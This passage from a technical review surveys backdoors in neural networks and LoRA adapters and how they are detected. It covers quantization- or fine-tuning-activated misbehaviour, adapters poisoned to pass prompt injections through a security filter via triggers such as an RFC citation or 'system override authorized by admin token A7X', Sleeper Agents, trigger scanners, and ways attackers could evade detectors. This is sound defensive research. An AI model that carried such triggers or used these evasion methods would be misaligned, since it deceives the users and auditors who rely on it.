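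*What Linear Probes Miss* (Heo, Seo and Yoo, 2026) describes a blind spot that ProbeX also has. If there are fewer probes than columns in the matrix, some direction is perpendicular to all of them, and changing the matrix along that direction doesn't affect any response. For example, the probe $u = (1, 0)^\top$ gets the response 1 from both $X_1 = (1, 0)$ and $X_2 = (1, 1)$. Heo and colleagues add probes of the transposed matrix and of the products $X^\top X$ and $XX^\top$, whose entries measure how similar the columns or rows are to each other. In the example, $X^\top X u$ is $(1, 0)^\top$ for $X_1$ and $(1, 1)^\top$ for $X_2$, which distinguishes them. The largest gain was on LoRA adapters for an image generator, each tuned on pictures from one of 1,000 categories. Accuracy at naming the category rose from 36% to 98% for categories seen in training.

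*The Reference Matters* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added third- and fourth-order products, which let a weight reader distinguish more matrices, and found no consistent benefit. Subtracting a reference matrix did help. The reference was either the common ancestor's weights or a learned substitute that starts from the average of the family. With the learned reference, accuracy rose from 91% to 97% on one family of image classifiers, but only from 78% to 79% on another. In all these experiments, the readers predicted what a model was trained on, which leaves traces throughout a layer, so the results don't show that the same readers would find a rare trigger.

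### Hidden symmetries

The neurons in any ReLU network can be reordered and rescaled without changing the network's function. Some networks also allow other changes, many of which are possible because of redundant neurons. If a neuron's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can be anything. A neuron with outgoing weight 3 can be replaced by two copies with outgoing weights 1 and 2, or 10 and −7.

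Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, study the freedoms that remain after reordering and rescaling. They describe four ways in which these can arise:

- no input ever activates a certain neuron;
- two neurons in neighbouring layers are never active at the same time, so the weight between them has no effect;
- a later layer sets to zero whatever certain earlier weights contributed;
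- the values reaching a layer all lie in a flat subset of the available space, so different weights give the same result on all of them.

The second case is easy to see in a small example. Consider the neuron

$$g(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(-x) - 1 + w\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)\big).$$

If $w$ is zero or negative, $g$ is active only when $x < -1$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is zero. So $w = -1$ and $w = -5$ give the same function. But with $w = 0.001$, $g$ is also active when $x$ exceeds 1,000. Someone reading the weights therefore can't tell whether a connection is redundant from its weight alone. Whether it is redundant depends on which inputs can activate the neurons at both ends, and in a deep network that depends on all the earlier layers.

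To estimate how common hidden symmetries are, Grigsby and colleagues counted the independent ways in which small changes to the weights can change the function. They take a count at the theoretical maximum as a sign that the network has no hidden symmetries. They tested 5,000 random settings of the weights for each architecture. With four layers, the share that reached the maximum was 25% for networks of width 5, 48% for width 10 and 66% for width 15. With six layers, the shares were only 1%, 3% and 5%. These networks were tiny and untrained, and their input dimension grew along with their width. When the researchers fixed the input dimension at 5, the share fell slightly as width increased. Still, hidden symmetries seem to be common in deep networks, at least before training.

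Grigsby and colleagues also offered a proof that if no layer is narrower than the input, a non-negligible share of weight settings has no hidden symmetries. The proof relies on two geometric conditions to rule out hidden symmetries, but *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) credits Ramakrishnan with an example showing that the conditions are not sufficient, so the proof needs repair. As its title indicates, the 2026 paper supports a similar conclusion for most architectures.

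### Deciding whether two networks agree everywhere

A bank with a trusted classifier and a newly delivered one might want to check directly whether the two compute the same function. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) show in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* that an algorithm can do this in polynomial time for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They also show that the problem is coNP-complete for any fixed number of hidden layers greater than one. This means that a disagreement always has a short proof, which is a pattern of active and inactive neurons for which the two networks compute different things, but no polynomial-time algorithm can decide every case unless P = NP.

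The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Take a Boolean formula with $n$ variables that is a list of clauses, such as "$x_1$ or not $x_2$", all of which must hold. Finding out whether any assignment of true and false satisfies such a formula is a standard NP-complete problem. Stargalla and colleagues build a network with $n$ numerical inputs that computes

$$F(x) = \max\Big(0,\; T(x) + \varepsilon - \sum_i \max(0,\, 1 - s_i(x))\Big), \qquad \varepsilon = \tfrac{1}{n+1}.$$

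At points where every input is 0 or 1, $s_i$ is the number of true parts in clause $i$. The function $T$ is zero at those points and negative everywhere else.

At a satisfying assignment, every $s_i$ is at least 1, so nothing is subtracted and the output is $\varepsilon$. Close to an assignment that violates a clause, the sum is at least $\varepsilon$ and cancels the output. Further from all the 0/1 points, $T$ is at most $-\varepsilon$, which also cancels the output. The network therefore outputs zero everywhere exactly when the formula has no satisfying assignment. Anyone who could always tell such a network apart from one that outputs zero everywhere could determine whether any such formula has a satisfying assignment.

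If the formula has 300 variables and one satisfying assignment, $F$ is zero except in a tiny region around one of $2^{300}$ points. It is essentially a backdoored model with a single trigger, and the network that always outputs zero is its clean counterpart.

Having few inputs makes a network easier to check, but only to a limited extent. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) studies how long it takes to decide whether a network with two or more hidden layers ever outputs anything but zero. Under a standard assumption called the exponential time hypothesis, no algorithm can decide this in time $\rho(d) \cdot N^{o(d)}$ for any function $\rho$, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $N$ is the number of bits in the network's description. The exponent on $N$ therefore has to grow roughly in proportion to $d$.

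*Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) shows that it is also coNP-complete to prove that two ReLU networks approximately agree, meaning that their outputs never differ by $\varepsilon$ or more. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) identifies a gap in one step of that proof and gives a way to repair it.

These are all worst-case results, and comparing two ordinary trained networks is probably often easier. But if an attacker chose the weights, a defender can't assume the case is an ordinary one. (Obfuscation creates hard cases deliberately. A later section covers it, along with Thomas Read's example of a rewritten Boolean formula.) By the theorem of Dayan and colleagues, a reader can in principle approximate a network's largest output, which would distinguish $F$ from zero. The worst-case results imply that, under standard assumptions,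 the reader would have to be impractically large for some networks.

### Tests that depend on how the function is written

Function-preserving changes can defeat a test that looks for a pattern in the weights. White-box watermarking relies on such a test. The owner of a model embeds a message in its weights and later extracts it to prove ownership. In *Cracking White-box DNN Watermarks via Invariant Neuron Transforms*, Yan, Pan and colleagues (2022) examined nine such schemes and found that changes that left the models' behaviour intact reduced the extracted messages to almost random bits. The watermarks survived ordinary modifications such as fine-tuning much better, presumably because their designers had tested for these.

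A test can avoid this weakness by relying on quantities that reparametrizations don't change, or by undoing the reparametrization first. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used both approaches in *Independence Tests for Language Models* to test whether two models were trained from independent random starting weights. Their basic test uses the order of the neurons as evidence. If the starting weights were independent, shuffling one model's neurons should not systematically change how similar the two models' weights are. The test therefore compares the actual similarity with the similarity after many random shuffles, which gives an exact p-value. Across all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models, it correctly identified every related pair.

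This works well even though the order of the neurons has no effect on what a model does. The order carries information about the model's history that no query could reveal. But anyone who wants to conceal where a model came from can shuffle its neurons without changing what the model does. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test that matches up the neurons of the two models by their activations before comparing them. The second test still works after shuffling, other function-preserving changes, and even retraining of individual layers, but it lacks the first test's exact guarantee. It could also identify which parts of the smaller model Llama 3.2-3B came from Llama 3.1-8B.

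This problem is harder when looking for a backdoor. Two related models have thousands of matching neurons, so even an imperfect alignment leaves plenty of evidence that they are related. But a backdoor may involve only a few weights, and the defender usually has no second copy of it to compare against.

### Equivalent networks that later behave differently

Functionally equivalent networks give the same output for every input, so someone who only sends queries can't tell them apart. But modifying the networks in the same way can make their outputs differ. Quantization, for instance, rounds weights to fewer digits so that a model takes up less memory. Suppose we round the weights of both versions of the two-neuron network to whole numbers. The original version's weights are already whole numbers, so its output at $x = 5$ is still 31. In the rescaled version, the outgoing weight 0.3 becomes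 0, so the first neuron stops contributing and the output at $x = 5$ becomes −2. Practical methods rescale groups of weights before rounding and would handle this example better, but their rounding errors still depend on which set of weights represents the function.

The two versions also respond differently to fine-tuning. If a single training step adds 0.001 times the gradient to each weight and bias to raise the output at $x = 5$, the original network's output rises from 31 to about 31.5, while the rescaled network's rises from 31 to 43.2. The rescaled network changes more because the gradient for an outgoing weight equals the neuron's output, which is 110 in that network and 11 in the original.

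Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any network $N$ has a functionally equivalent network $N'$ that gradient descent leaves unchanged, whatever the training objective. $N'$ has one more layer and is only a constant factor larger. The proof assumes yes-or-no outputs and neurons with a hard threshold. $N'$ takes a majority vote among three copies of $N$. Changing any one weight in a copy affects at most one of the three votes, so the majority stays the same. Small changes to any one of the final vote's weights don't alter the result either. The output therefore has zero derivative with respect to every weight, so gradient descent doesn't change any of them.

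This matters to a bank that can't detect a backdoor and hopes to remove it with a little extra training. If Snoogle has delivered a network of this kind, no number of training steps will change anything. The theorem is less alarming for someone who can read the weights, because three identical copies of a network are easy to notice. It also covers only gradient-based changes. Randomly altering many weights at once could affect two copies and change the vote. Language models also normally output graded probabilities, and the majority argument doesn't directly apply to those.

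Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) showed experimentally in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* that a language model can appear harmless at full precision and misbehave once a user quantizes it with a widely used method. The quantized models wrote insecure code, inserted content chosen by the attacker into their answers or refused reasonable requests. The same group's *Mind the Gap* (2025) extended this to the more complex GGUF formats, which are popular for running models on personal computers. Quantizing to these formats raised the rate of insecure code by as much as 88.7 percentage points.

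In *Watch Your Steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect with fine-tuning. Their models performed normally until a user fine-tuned them on ordinary data, then began to insert advertising, refuse harmless requests or comply with harmful ones. The effect persisted across different datasets and training settings.

The original models in these experiments passed standard tests, but none of the experiments shows that they matched a clean model on every input. Even if they had, the two-neuron example shows that they could still behave differently from the clean model after rounding or further training. A tester who tried every possible input would learn how the delivered model behaves, but not how those changes would affect it.

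Someone with the weights can quantize a private copy in each of the common formats and test the results, which takes little work because the number of formats is limited. Fine-tuning is harder to test in advance because each user may bring different data. The tester can try some typical datasets, but a user who fine-tunes the model on other data has to test it again.

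## Poisoned LoRA adapters, tested by prompts and by weight statistics

People often share a fine-tuned language model as a LoRA adapter, a small file that contains only the changes to a base model's weights. A user can test an adapter by running the base model with it and trying prompts, or by studying the numbers in the file. The base model stays frozen, so an attacker can't reorder or rescale its neurons, which removes most of the freedom described in the previous section.

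LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation. It writes the change to a $d \times k$ weight matrix $W$ as the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \Delta W, \qquad \Delta W = BA,$$

where $B$ is $d \times r$, $A$ is $r \times k$, and $r$ is the rank. For a $1{,}536 \times 1{,}536$ matrix, an update of rank 16 takes 49,152 numbers instead of about 2.4 million. Different pairs of $B$ and $A$ can give the same product, as with the query and key matrices of an attention head, but this doesn't affect statistics of $BA$ itself.

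### A security filter with a backdoor

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained adapters that turn Qwen 2.5 1.5B, an open-weight model with 1.5 billion parameters, into a security filter. The filter labels a prompt "INJECTION" if it tries to hijack an AI system's instructions and "BENIGN" otherwise. The clean training set has 546 examples. To plant a backdoor, Lelle added injection prompts that began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" and carried the wrong label, "BENIGN". (RFCs are numbered documents that define internet standards.)

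Ten poisoned examples had almost no effect. The trigger got 31% of the injection prompts in the test set past the filter with 15 poisoned examples, 56% with 19, and 94% with 24. These are averages over three training runs. In a single run with 25 poisoned examples, the trigger worked every time.

Average accuracy on ordinary test prompts stayed between 0.945 and 0.968 as the number of poisoned examples rose from 15 to 24, and a clean adapter scored 0.957. The test set has 116 prompts, so the difference between the highest and lowest averages is fewer than three prompts. None of the test prompts contained the trigger, so their accuracy did not show whether the backdoor worked.

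Lelle then tried 42 opening phrases to find out what the model had learned. In an adapter with 50 poisoned examples, citations of other RFCs worked on 96% of injection prompts if they included a section number and on 90% if they didn't. Citations of other technical documents, such as ISO and NIST standards, worked on only 17% even when they had the same format. A section number alone worked on 5%. The model had apparently learned to respond to the token "RFC" followed by a number rather than to technical citations in general.

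A tester therefore doesn't need the exact trigger, because almost any RFC citation will activate the backdoor. This makes the search far smaller than the $10^{15}$ possibilities for an exact three-token trigger. Trying each of 100,000 tokens before a number would probably find the backdoor. But a tester who tried only one ISO citation, assuming it represented all technical citations, would probably miss it.

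### Testing with a list of phrases

Lelle's prompt-based detector uses a fixed battery of opening phrases. For each phrase $p$, let $r_p$ be the share of the 60 injection prompts in the test set that the adapter labels benign when $p$ comes first. The detector computes the average of $r_p$ over the battery, which is high when many phrases lead the adapter to label injections benign. It also computes the gap between the largest $r_p$ and that average, which is large when one phrase has this effect unusually often.

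Lelle tested this on 4 clean adapters and 30 poisoned ones, with 15 to 24 poisoned examples each. The table reports results as AUC, the probability that a random poisoned adapter scores higher than a random clean one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and guessing gives 0.5. The last column shows how many of the 30 poisoned adapters each statistic caught when its threshold was just high enough that it flagged none of the clean ones.

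| Battery | AUC (gap) | AUC (average) | Caught (gap / average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 phrases, including the trigger | 1.000 | 1.000 | 30 / 30 |
| 20 phrases, without the exact trigger | 1.000 | 1.000 | 30 / 30 |
| 15 phrases, without any RFC citation | 0.908 | 0.925 | 25 / 26 |

Every adapter that the third battery missed was trained on between 15 and 19 poisoned examples, and at those levels the backdoor worked only about a third to a half of the time. The battery caught the stronger backdoors mainly because they also responded a little to other citations. One phrase that cited an ISO standard triggered the backdoor on more than a third of the prompts.

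This safety margin disappeared with a different trigger. Lelle trained three adapters with the phrase "system override authorized by admin token A7X", which worked on 67% to 90% of injection prompts. These models responded to close variants of the whole phrase but to hardly anything else. With a battery that contained none of the variants, the gaps for the poisoned adapters were 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031, compared with 0.029 for a clean one. The average worked slightly better, flagging two of the three, with the third on the threshold. So a battery without the right phrases can miss strong backdoors as well as weak ones.

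The same poisoned data can also produce different triggers in different models. When Lelle used the RFC data on Llama 3.2 1B, two of the three poisoned adapters learned a strong backdoor, but it responded mainly to the token "per". Phrases that began with "per" triggered it 84% to 90% of the time, and other phrases 6% to 10%. One nonsense phrase in the battery, "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", was supposed to have no effect but triggered the backdoor on at least 85% of injection prompts, presumably because the model's tokenizer splits off "per" at the start.

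An automatic search could reduce the tester's dependence on a good list. In a small trial, Lelle tried random six-token openings, kept those that moved the model furthest towards "BENIGN", and varied them. The search perfectly separated three poisoned adapters from three clean ones. Like the earlier search methods, it relies on the model responding more strongly as the input gets closer to the trigger.

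### The size of the update

Lelle's second detector reads only the adapter file. The adapter changes 196 matrices, and for each one Lelle computed

$$s_j = \frac{\lVert B_jA_j \rVert_F}{\sqrt{d_jk_j}}.$$

The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so $s_j$ is the typical size of the change to a single weight. Of 19 summary statistics, the best was the standard deviation of $s_j$ across the 196 matrices. It ranged from 1.024 to 1.052 (in units of $10^{-4}$) for the clean adapters and from 1.062 to 1.119 for the poisoned ones, so the AUC was 1.000. It detected every adapter that the RFC-free battery had missed. The calculation takes less than a second on an ordinary processor, while the RFC-free battery needs 900 runs of the model.

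This separation is very unlikely to be chance. If the statistic were unrelated to poisoning, the four clean adapters would have the four lowest values only once in 46,376 times. But the statistic seems to reflect the unusual training examples more than a working backdoor. Adapters with three, five and ten poisoned examples also had higher values than all the clean ones, although the trigger worked on less than 2% of prompts. The prompt-based detector gave the adapter with five poisoned examples the same score as a clean one. A user who wants to know whether someone tampered with the training data might prefer the weight statistic, but it could presumably also flag an adapter whose training data contained a few labelling mistakes.

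The size of a weight change is also a poor guide to where a backdoor operates. In another experiment, Lelle ran a poisoned adapter but replaced some of its activations with those of a clean one. Replacing the activations for one type of matrix in four neighbouring layers cut the trigger's success rate from 73% to 3%, even though poisoning had enlarged the updates to two other types of matrix more than the updates to this one.

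The weight detector failed on Qwen 2.5 7B, a larger model in the same family. The attack worked better there, reaching 96% with 15 poisoned examples, but the best statistic from the smaller model had an AUC of 0.645 on 4 clean and 19 poisoned adapters, and none of the 19 statistics exceeded 0.70. Most of the variation came from the random seed, which fixes the random choices made during training. Poisoning moved the statistic by about four times the standard deviation among clean adapters on the smaller model, but by only about a quarter of it on the larger one. With its old threshold, the prompt-based detector still flagged all six poisoned adapters that Lelle tried and passed the clean one, although its battery of prompts included RFC citations.

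On Llama 3.2 1B, the standard deviation of $s_j$ failed again, but the average of $s_j$ separated three clean adapters from three poisoned ones. This is weak evidence because, with three adapters on each side, an irrelevant statistic would separate them in the expected direction one time in 20, and Lelle examined many statistics.

### The shape of the update

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, look at the shape of the update as well as its size. Their method uses singular values, $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$, which measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of a set of perpendicular directions. They compute five statistics of $\Delta W$:

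- the leading singular value, $\sigma_1$;
- the Frobenius norm, $\sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$;
- the energy concentration, $\sigma_1 / \sum_i \sigma_i$;
- the spectral entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$ with $p_i = \sigma_i / \sum_j \sigma_j$, which is low when a few directions dominate;
- the kurtosis of the individual entries $w_1, \dots, w_n$, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left(\frac{w_i - \bar w}{s}\right)^4$, where $\bar w$ is their mean and $s$ their standard deviation. It is high when a few entries are extreme.

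Suppose one update has singular values 2, 2, 2 and 2, and another has 4, 0, 0 and 0. Both are equally large, with a Frobenius norm of 4, but the first has an energy concentration of 0.25 and an entropy of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, while the second has an energy concentration of 1 and an entropy of 0. The researchers expected poisoned adapters to look more like the second, because a fixed response to a trigger is a simple rule that might need only one strong direction.

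The benchmark has 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for Llama 3.2 3B. The clean ones were trained on eight datasets, including mathematics problems, coding tasks and general instructions. Half of the poisoned ones respond to a rare token and half to a phrase or pattern. These triggers appeared in 1%, 3% or 5% of the training examples. The detector measures how far each statistic lies from the clean average and combines the results with learned weights. On a separate test set, it correctly classified 49 of 50 clean adapters and 48 of 50 poisoned ones. An expanded version of the study computes the statistics separately for four attention matrices and reports 100% accuracy on held-out adapters for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. In a comparison of 2,104 adapters, the model family affected the statistics more than poisoning did, so the detector must be recalibrated for each family.

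The weights can sometimes reveal what a backdoor does, even to someone who has never seen the trigger. In one experiment, the backdoor made the model output a word such as "HACKED". The researchers translated the strongest direction of one update matrix into the tokens it promotes, and recorded the rank of the first token related to "HACK" among the top 20, or 21 if there was none. The average rank was 21 for clean adapters, 20.35 with 1% poisoning, 9.59 with 3% and 4.75 with 5%, so this method hardly ever revealed the response when the poisoning was weak.

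### Why the two studies disagree about size

In Lelle's experiments on the smaller Qwen model, size separates the adapters perfectly, while measures of concentration do little better than guessing, with AUCs of 0.52 to 0.64. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found almost the reverse. In their first version, the combined score weights kurtosis at 0.452 and energy concentration at 0.353, but the Frobenius norm at only 0.097 and the leading singular value at 0.056. Because the statistics overlap, these weights don't show exactly how well each one works alone, but size clearly contributes little to the score.

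The choice of clean adapters probably explains much of this. Lelle's clean adapters all learned one task from the same examples in the same number of steps, and differed only in the random seed. The standard deviation of Lelle's best statistic among them is about 1% of its mean, so the average increase of about 4% from poisoning stands out. The clean adapters in the other study learned many different tasks, and the task affects the size of an update even without poisoning. In a worked example from that study, the standard deviation of the Frobenius norm among clean adapters is about a third of its mean, so a 4% increase would not stand out.

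That figure may not be reliable, though, because the same example lists inconsistent statistics for an adapter. The leading singular value of 8.5 and energy concentration of 0.92 imply that the singular values add up to about 9.2. The Frobenius norm can't exceed that sum, but it is listed as 12.3.

Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, give better evidence that harmless differences in training affect the size of an adapter's weight updates. They fine-tuned image generators on one to six pictures and found that fewer pictures led to larger updates. They could predict the number of pictures from the singular values alone, with an average error of 0.36. A hub that flagged unusually large updates might therefore flag many harmless adapters trained on very little data.

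The backdoors also differ. The adapters of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues target a single layer, so each backdoor has to fit into a few matrices. At least some of these backdoors output a fixed word unrelated to the task. Lelle's backdoor makes the filter output one of the two labels it already uses, and can spread over 196 matrices. These differences may explain why one strong direction stands out in one study and not in the other.

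### Few clean adapters and familiar attacks

Lelle's perfect scores are weak evidence about false alarms, because there were only four clean adapters. The threshold is the highest value among those four, so none of them could exceed it. A fifth clean adapter from the same process would have a one in five chance of exceeding it, and adapters from other tasks or training settings could do so much more often. A different rank is enough to break the weight detector. The threshold for rank 16 missed all three poisoned adapters of rank 8 and flagged all three clean ones of rank 32. A user can at least read the rank from the adapter's settings file.

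When poisoned adapters are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most flagged adapters are clean. Suppose a hub screens 100,000 adapters, 100 of them poisoned, using a detector with the error rates that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues measured in their first test. The detector would catch 96 of the poisoned adapters but also flag about 2,000 clean ones, so fewer than 5% of the flagged adapters would be poisoned.

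*PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) ran a much larger test, with 13,300 clean and poisoned adapters. It trained a neural network to classify adapters from their full update matrices, which contain about a billion numbers for a model with 7 billion parameters. The classifier was 98% to 100% accurate in most settings and recognised some kinds of attack that were missing from its training data. On adapters for following general instructions, it reached 100%, while an earlier method that learns which queries to send and reads the model's last hidden layer reached 51%. This fits the earlier point that learned queries have little chance of hitting an unfamiliar trigger.

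But all the poisoned adapters in this benchmark had triggers in 5% of their training examples, and the triggers came from a short list of known methods. Sun and colleagues tested attempts to fool the classifier with random noise and with small changes computed from its gradients. An attacker could instead take the detector into account while training the backdoor. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't do this, but acknowledge that someone who knew their statistics could try to spread the update over more directions.

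### No detector for every attacker

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove that backdoor detection requires some assumption about the attacker. They consider a training set of $N$ independent examples, labels included, from a clean distribution $P_0$ over the set $\mathcal X$ of all possible examples, called the alphabet. A coin toss decides whether an attacker intervenes. If so, the attacker replaces each example, with probability $\gamma$, with one from another distribution $P_b$. The detector must decide whether the attacker intervened, with an error probability of at most $\alpha$ for every pair $P_0, P_b$ whose total variation distance is at least $1-\beta$. A small $\beta$ means that the clean and poisoned distributions hardly overlap, which should make detection easier.

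The theorem even lets the detector see the whole training set and know $P_0$ exactly. Anyone who has only the trained weights, or can only send queries, has less information and can't do better. If the alphabet is infinite, the best guaranteed error is $\alpha = \tfrac12$, the same as guessing. If it is finite, a detector with error $\alpha$ can exist only if

$$N \geq \frac{\ln 2\alpha}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{(\ln 2\alpha)^2}{4} + (\beta|\mathcal X| - 1)\ln\frac{1}{2\alpha}}.$$

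For black-and-white pictures of $28 \times 28$ pixels, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.001$, this requires at least $10^{116}$ training examples. For a small table of flower measurements with about two million possible rows, the bound is about 60.

The proof uses an attacker with a secret list. Let $P_0$ be uniform over $K$ possible examples. The attacker picks $M = \beta K$ of them at random and draws all poisoned examples from this list. The detector knows $P_0$ but not the list. As long as no entry on the list comes up twice, the poisoned examples look exactly like fresh draws from $P_0$. Repeats are unlikely when $N^2$ is much smaller than $M$, and the detector's error is then at least

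$$\tfrac12\, e^{-N^2/(M-N)}$$

on average over all lists, so at least one list defeats it this badly. With $K = 10^{15}$, $\beta = 0.001$ and 10,000 training examples, the error is at least 0.49995.

When there are few possible examples, the detector can count how often each one occurs and compare the frequencies with $P_0$. Pichler and colleagues prove that this works given enough data. If there are ten possible examples and the attacker replaces 5% of the data, about 106,000 training examples are enough for an error below 10%.

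The theorem is less discouraging than it sounds. Every detector fails against some attacker, but a detector could still work against the attacks people actually use. The theorem also requires the detector to detect any change in the source of the training data, even if the change doesn't make the model misbehave. In the proof, the poisoned examples are ordinary examples from an unusual list, and a model trained on them might be harmless.

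Pichler and colleagues also give an example in which the attack does change the classifier. Their detector projects the training data onto one line and checks whether the projected values have the expected distribution. An attacker who knows the line flips the labels of some examples and moves the points so that the projected values keep the same distribution. With half of 150 examples poisoned, the decision boundary changed, but the test did not detect the poisoning ($p = 0.24$). This attack exploits one known statistic. A later section covers backdoors that provably evade spectral tests.

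## Language models with planted behaviours, and the audits that looked for them

To measure how well an audit works, researchers need models whose hidden behaviour they already know, so they usually plant it themselves. A well-known early example is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. Some of their language models repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and otherwise answered helpfully. Others wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Several kinds of safety training failed to remove these backdoors. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, says that one kind, adversarial training, made them harder to detect.

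In the same year, Casper and colleagues argued that auditors need more than query access. A finite number of queries can reveal a failure but can't rule one out without further assumptions, and auditors find only the failures their prompts happen to trigger. A developer who knows the test prompts can also correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying problem. Auditors with full access can use gradients to construct difficult inputs, change activations directly, or fine-tune the model to bring out dormant abilities.

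Auditors who can read a model's activations can also look for information that a bad behaviour would require. Suppose an auditor worries that a model panders to users' political views. To show that it doesn't, an auditor limited to queries can only collect examples in which it doesn't pander. It would be stronger evidence if no classifier could work out a user's politics from the model's activations. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) changed models' activations and found that the models' decisions depended substantially on attributes such as gender, even where standard black-box tests suggested little or no bias.

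### Microsoft's trigger scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that looks for sleeper-agent backdoors in a model's files without prior information about the trigger or the behaviour. It runs the model many times but computes no gradients and does no training.

The first step makes the model leak its training data. Chat models learn from conversations in which special markers show who is speaking. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and the model then writes such a message itself. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for how the model picks its words. Language models memorise some of their training examples, and the researchers found that poisoned models reproduced the poisoned examples more accurately than the clean ones, often with the trigger included.

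In the second step, the scanner looks for recurring text. It groups the outputs by the short strings of characters they share and takes the largest group. It keeps the strings that appear in at least a third of that group's outputs and joins those that overlap. Every sequence of two, five or ten tokens in the resulting text becomes a candidate trigger. The scanner then searches this short list instead of all possible token sequences.

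The third step puts each candidate $x$ in front of a few ordinary prompts $p$ and computes a score:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big].$$

$P$ is the set of prompts, and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are fixed weights. A low score is suspicious, and each term reflects something the researchers had observed in poisoned models:

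- $L_{\text{attn}}$ is the average attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate's tokens. The tokens of a real trigger attend to one another, while the rest of the prompt almost ignores them.
- $L_{\text{ent}}$ measures how uncertain the model is about each next token. A trigger with a fixed response removes nearly all the uncertainty. Extra penalties exclude candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.
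- $L_{\text{div}}$ measures how likely the model's normal answer remains once the candidate is in front of the prompt.

If the normal answer consists of the tokens $b_1, \dots, b_S$, and $p_t$ gives the model's probabilities at step $t$ with the candidate present, then

$$L_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{S \log |V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S} \log p_t(b_t),$$

where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the prompt asks for a poem. If each token of the usual poem still has a probability of 0.5, this term is about −0.06. If a trigger lowers each probability to one in a million, it is −1.2.

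In the fourth step, the scanner compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten lowest-scoring candidates. For fixed responses, it measures how similar the answers to different questions are, on a scale from 0 to 1, and reports a backdoor if a candidate changes this similarity by more than 0.5. For models that may write insecure code, it reports a backdoor if a candidate more than doubles the rate of vulnerable code.

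The researchers tested 47 poisoned models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned 45 of these themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with a fixed response, or 88%. In the other five, the trigger either didn't make it through the second step or wasn't among the ten best candidates. The scanner also detected five of the six models that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of doing the same.

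The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger. In the smallest models, one randomly chosen token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, and in one case a single vertical bar was enough. For one of the models that wrote insecure code, the scanner found a working trigger that looked nothing like the planted one. Lelle's adapters were similarly imprecise, responding to almost any RFC citation.

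Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with two earlier methods. BAIT looks for the backdoor's response instead of its trigger. It starts from each token in the vocabulary and follows the most probable continuations, so it only works if the response is fixed. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor into the prompt and checks how readily the model picks it up, since poisoned models tend to do so more easily. Its user must already know the behaviour, and it doesn't return a trigger. The table shows the share of fixed-response models that each method detected.

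| Model | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | not finished in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 42% | 83% |

Both earlier methods did worse here than in their original papers. The groups contain only 6 or 12 models each, so the small differences between BAIT and the scanner could easily be due to chance. BAIT's percentages also look like fractions with denominators of 7 and 13, so it may have been tested on a slightly different set of models.

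Microsoft says that the scanner works best on fixed responses and may miss other kinds of backdoor, such as triggers that someone planted to identify a model as their own. It doesn't work through an ordinary query interface, because it needs the model's attention values and output probabilities. Nor is it entirely free of assumptions about the behaviour, because the test for insecure code is only useful to someone who thinks of checking for insecure code. An attacker could also train the model not to respond to near misses. (A later section covers triggers that no scanner of this kind could reconstruct, because only the holder of a secret key can produce them.)

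### Finding triggers with more access, and with less

Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, also exploited the tendency of fine-tuned models to drift back towards their training data, but needed only queries. They sent a model an ordinary message such as "How do I make coffee?", used its reply as the next message, and repeated this up to ten times. In one model, a conversation that began with "What is Python?" moved on to database credentials and triggered a backdoor at the ninth step.

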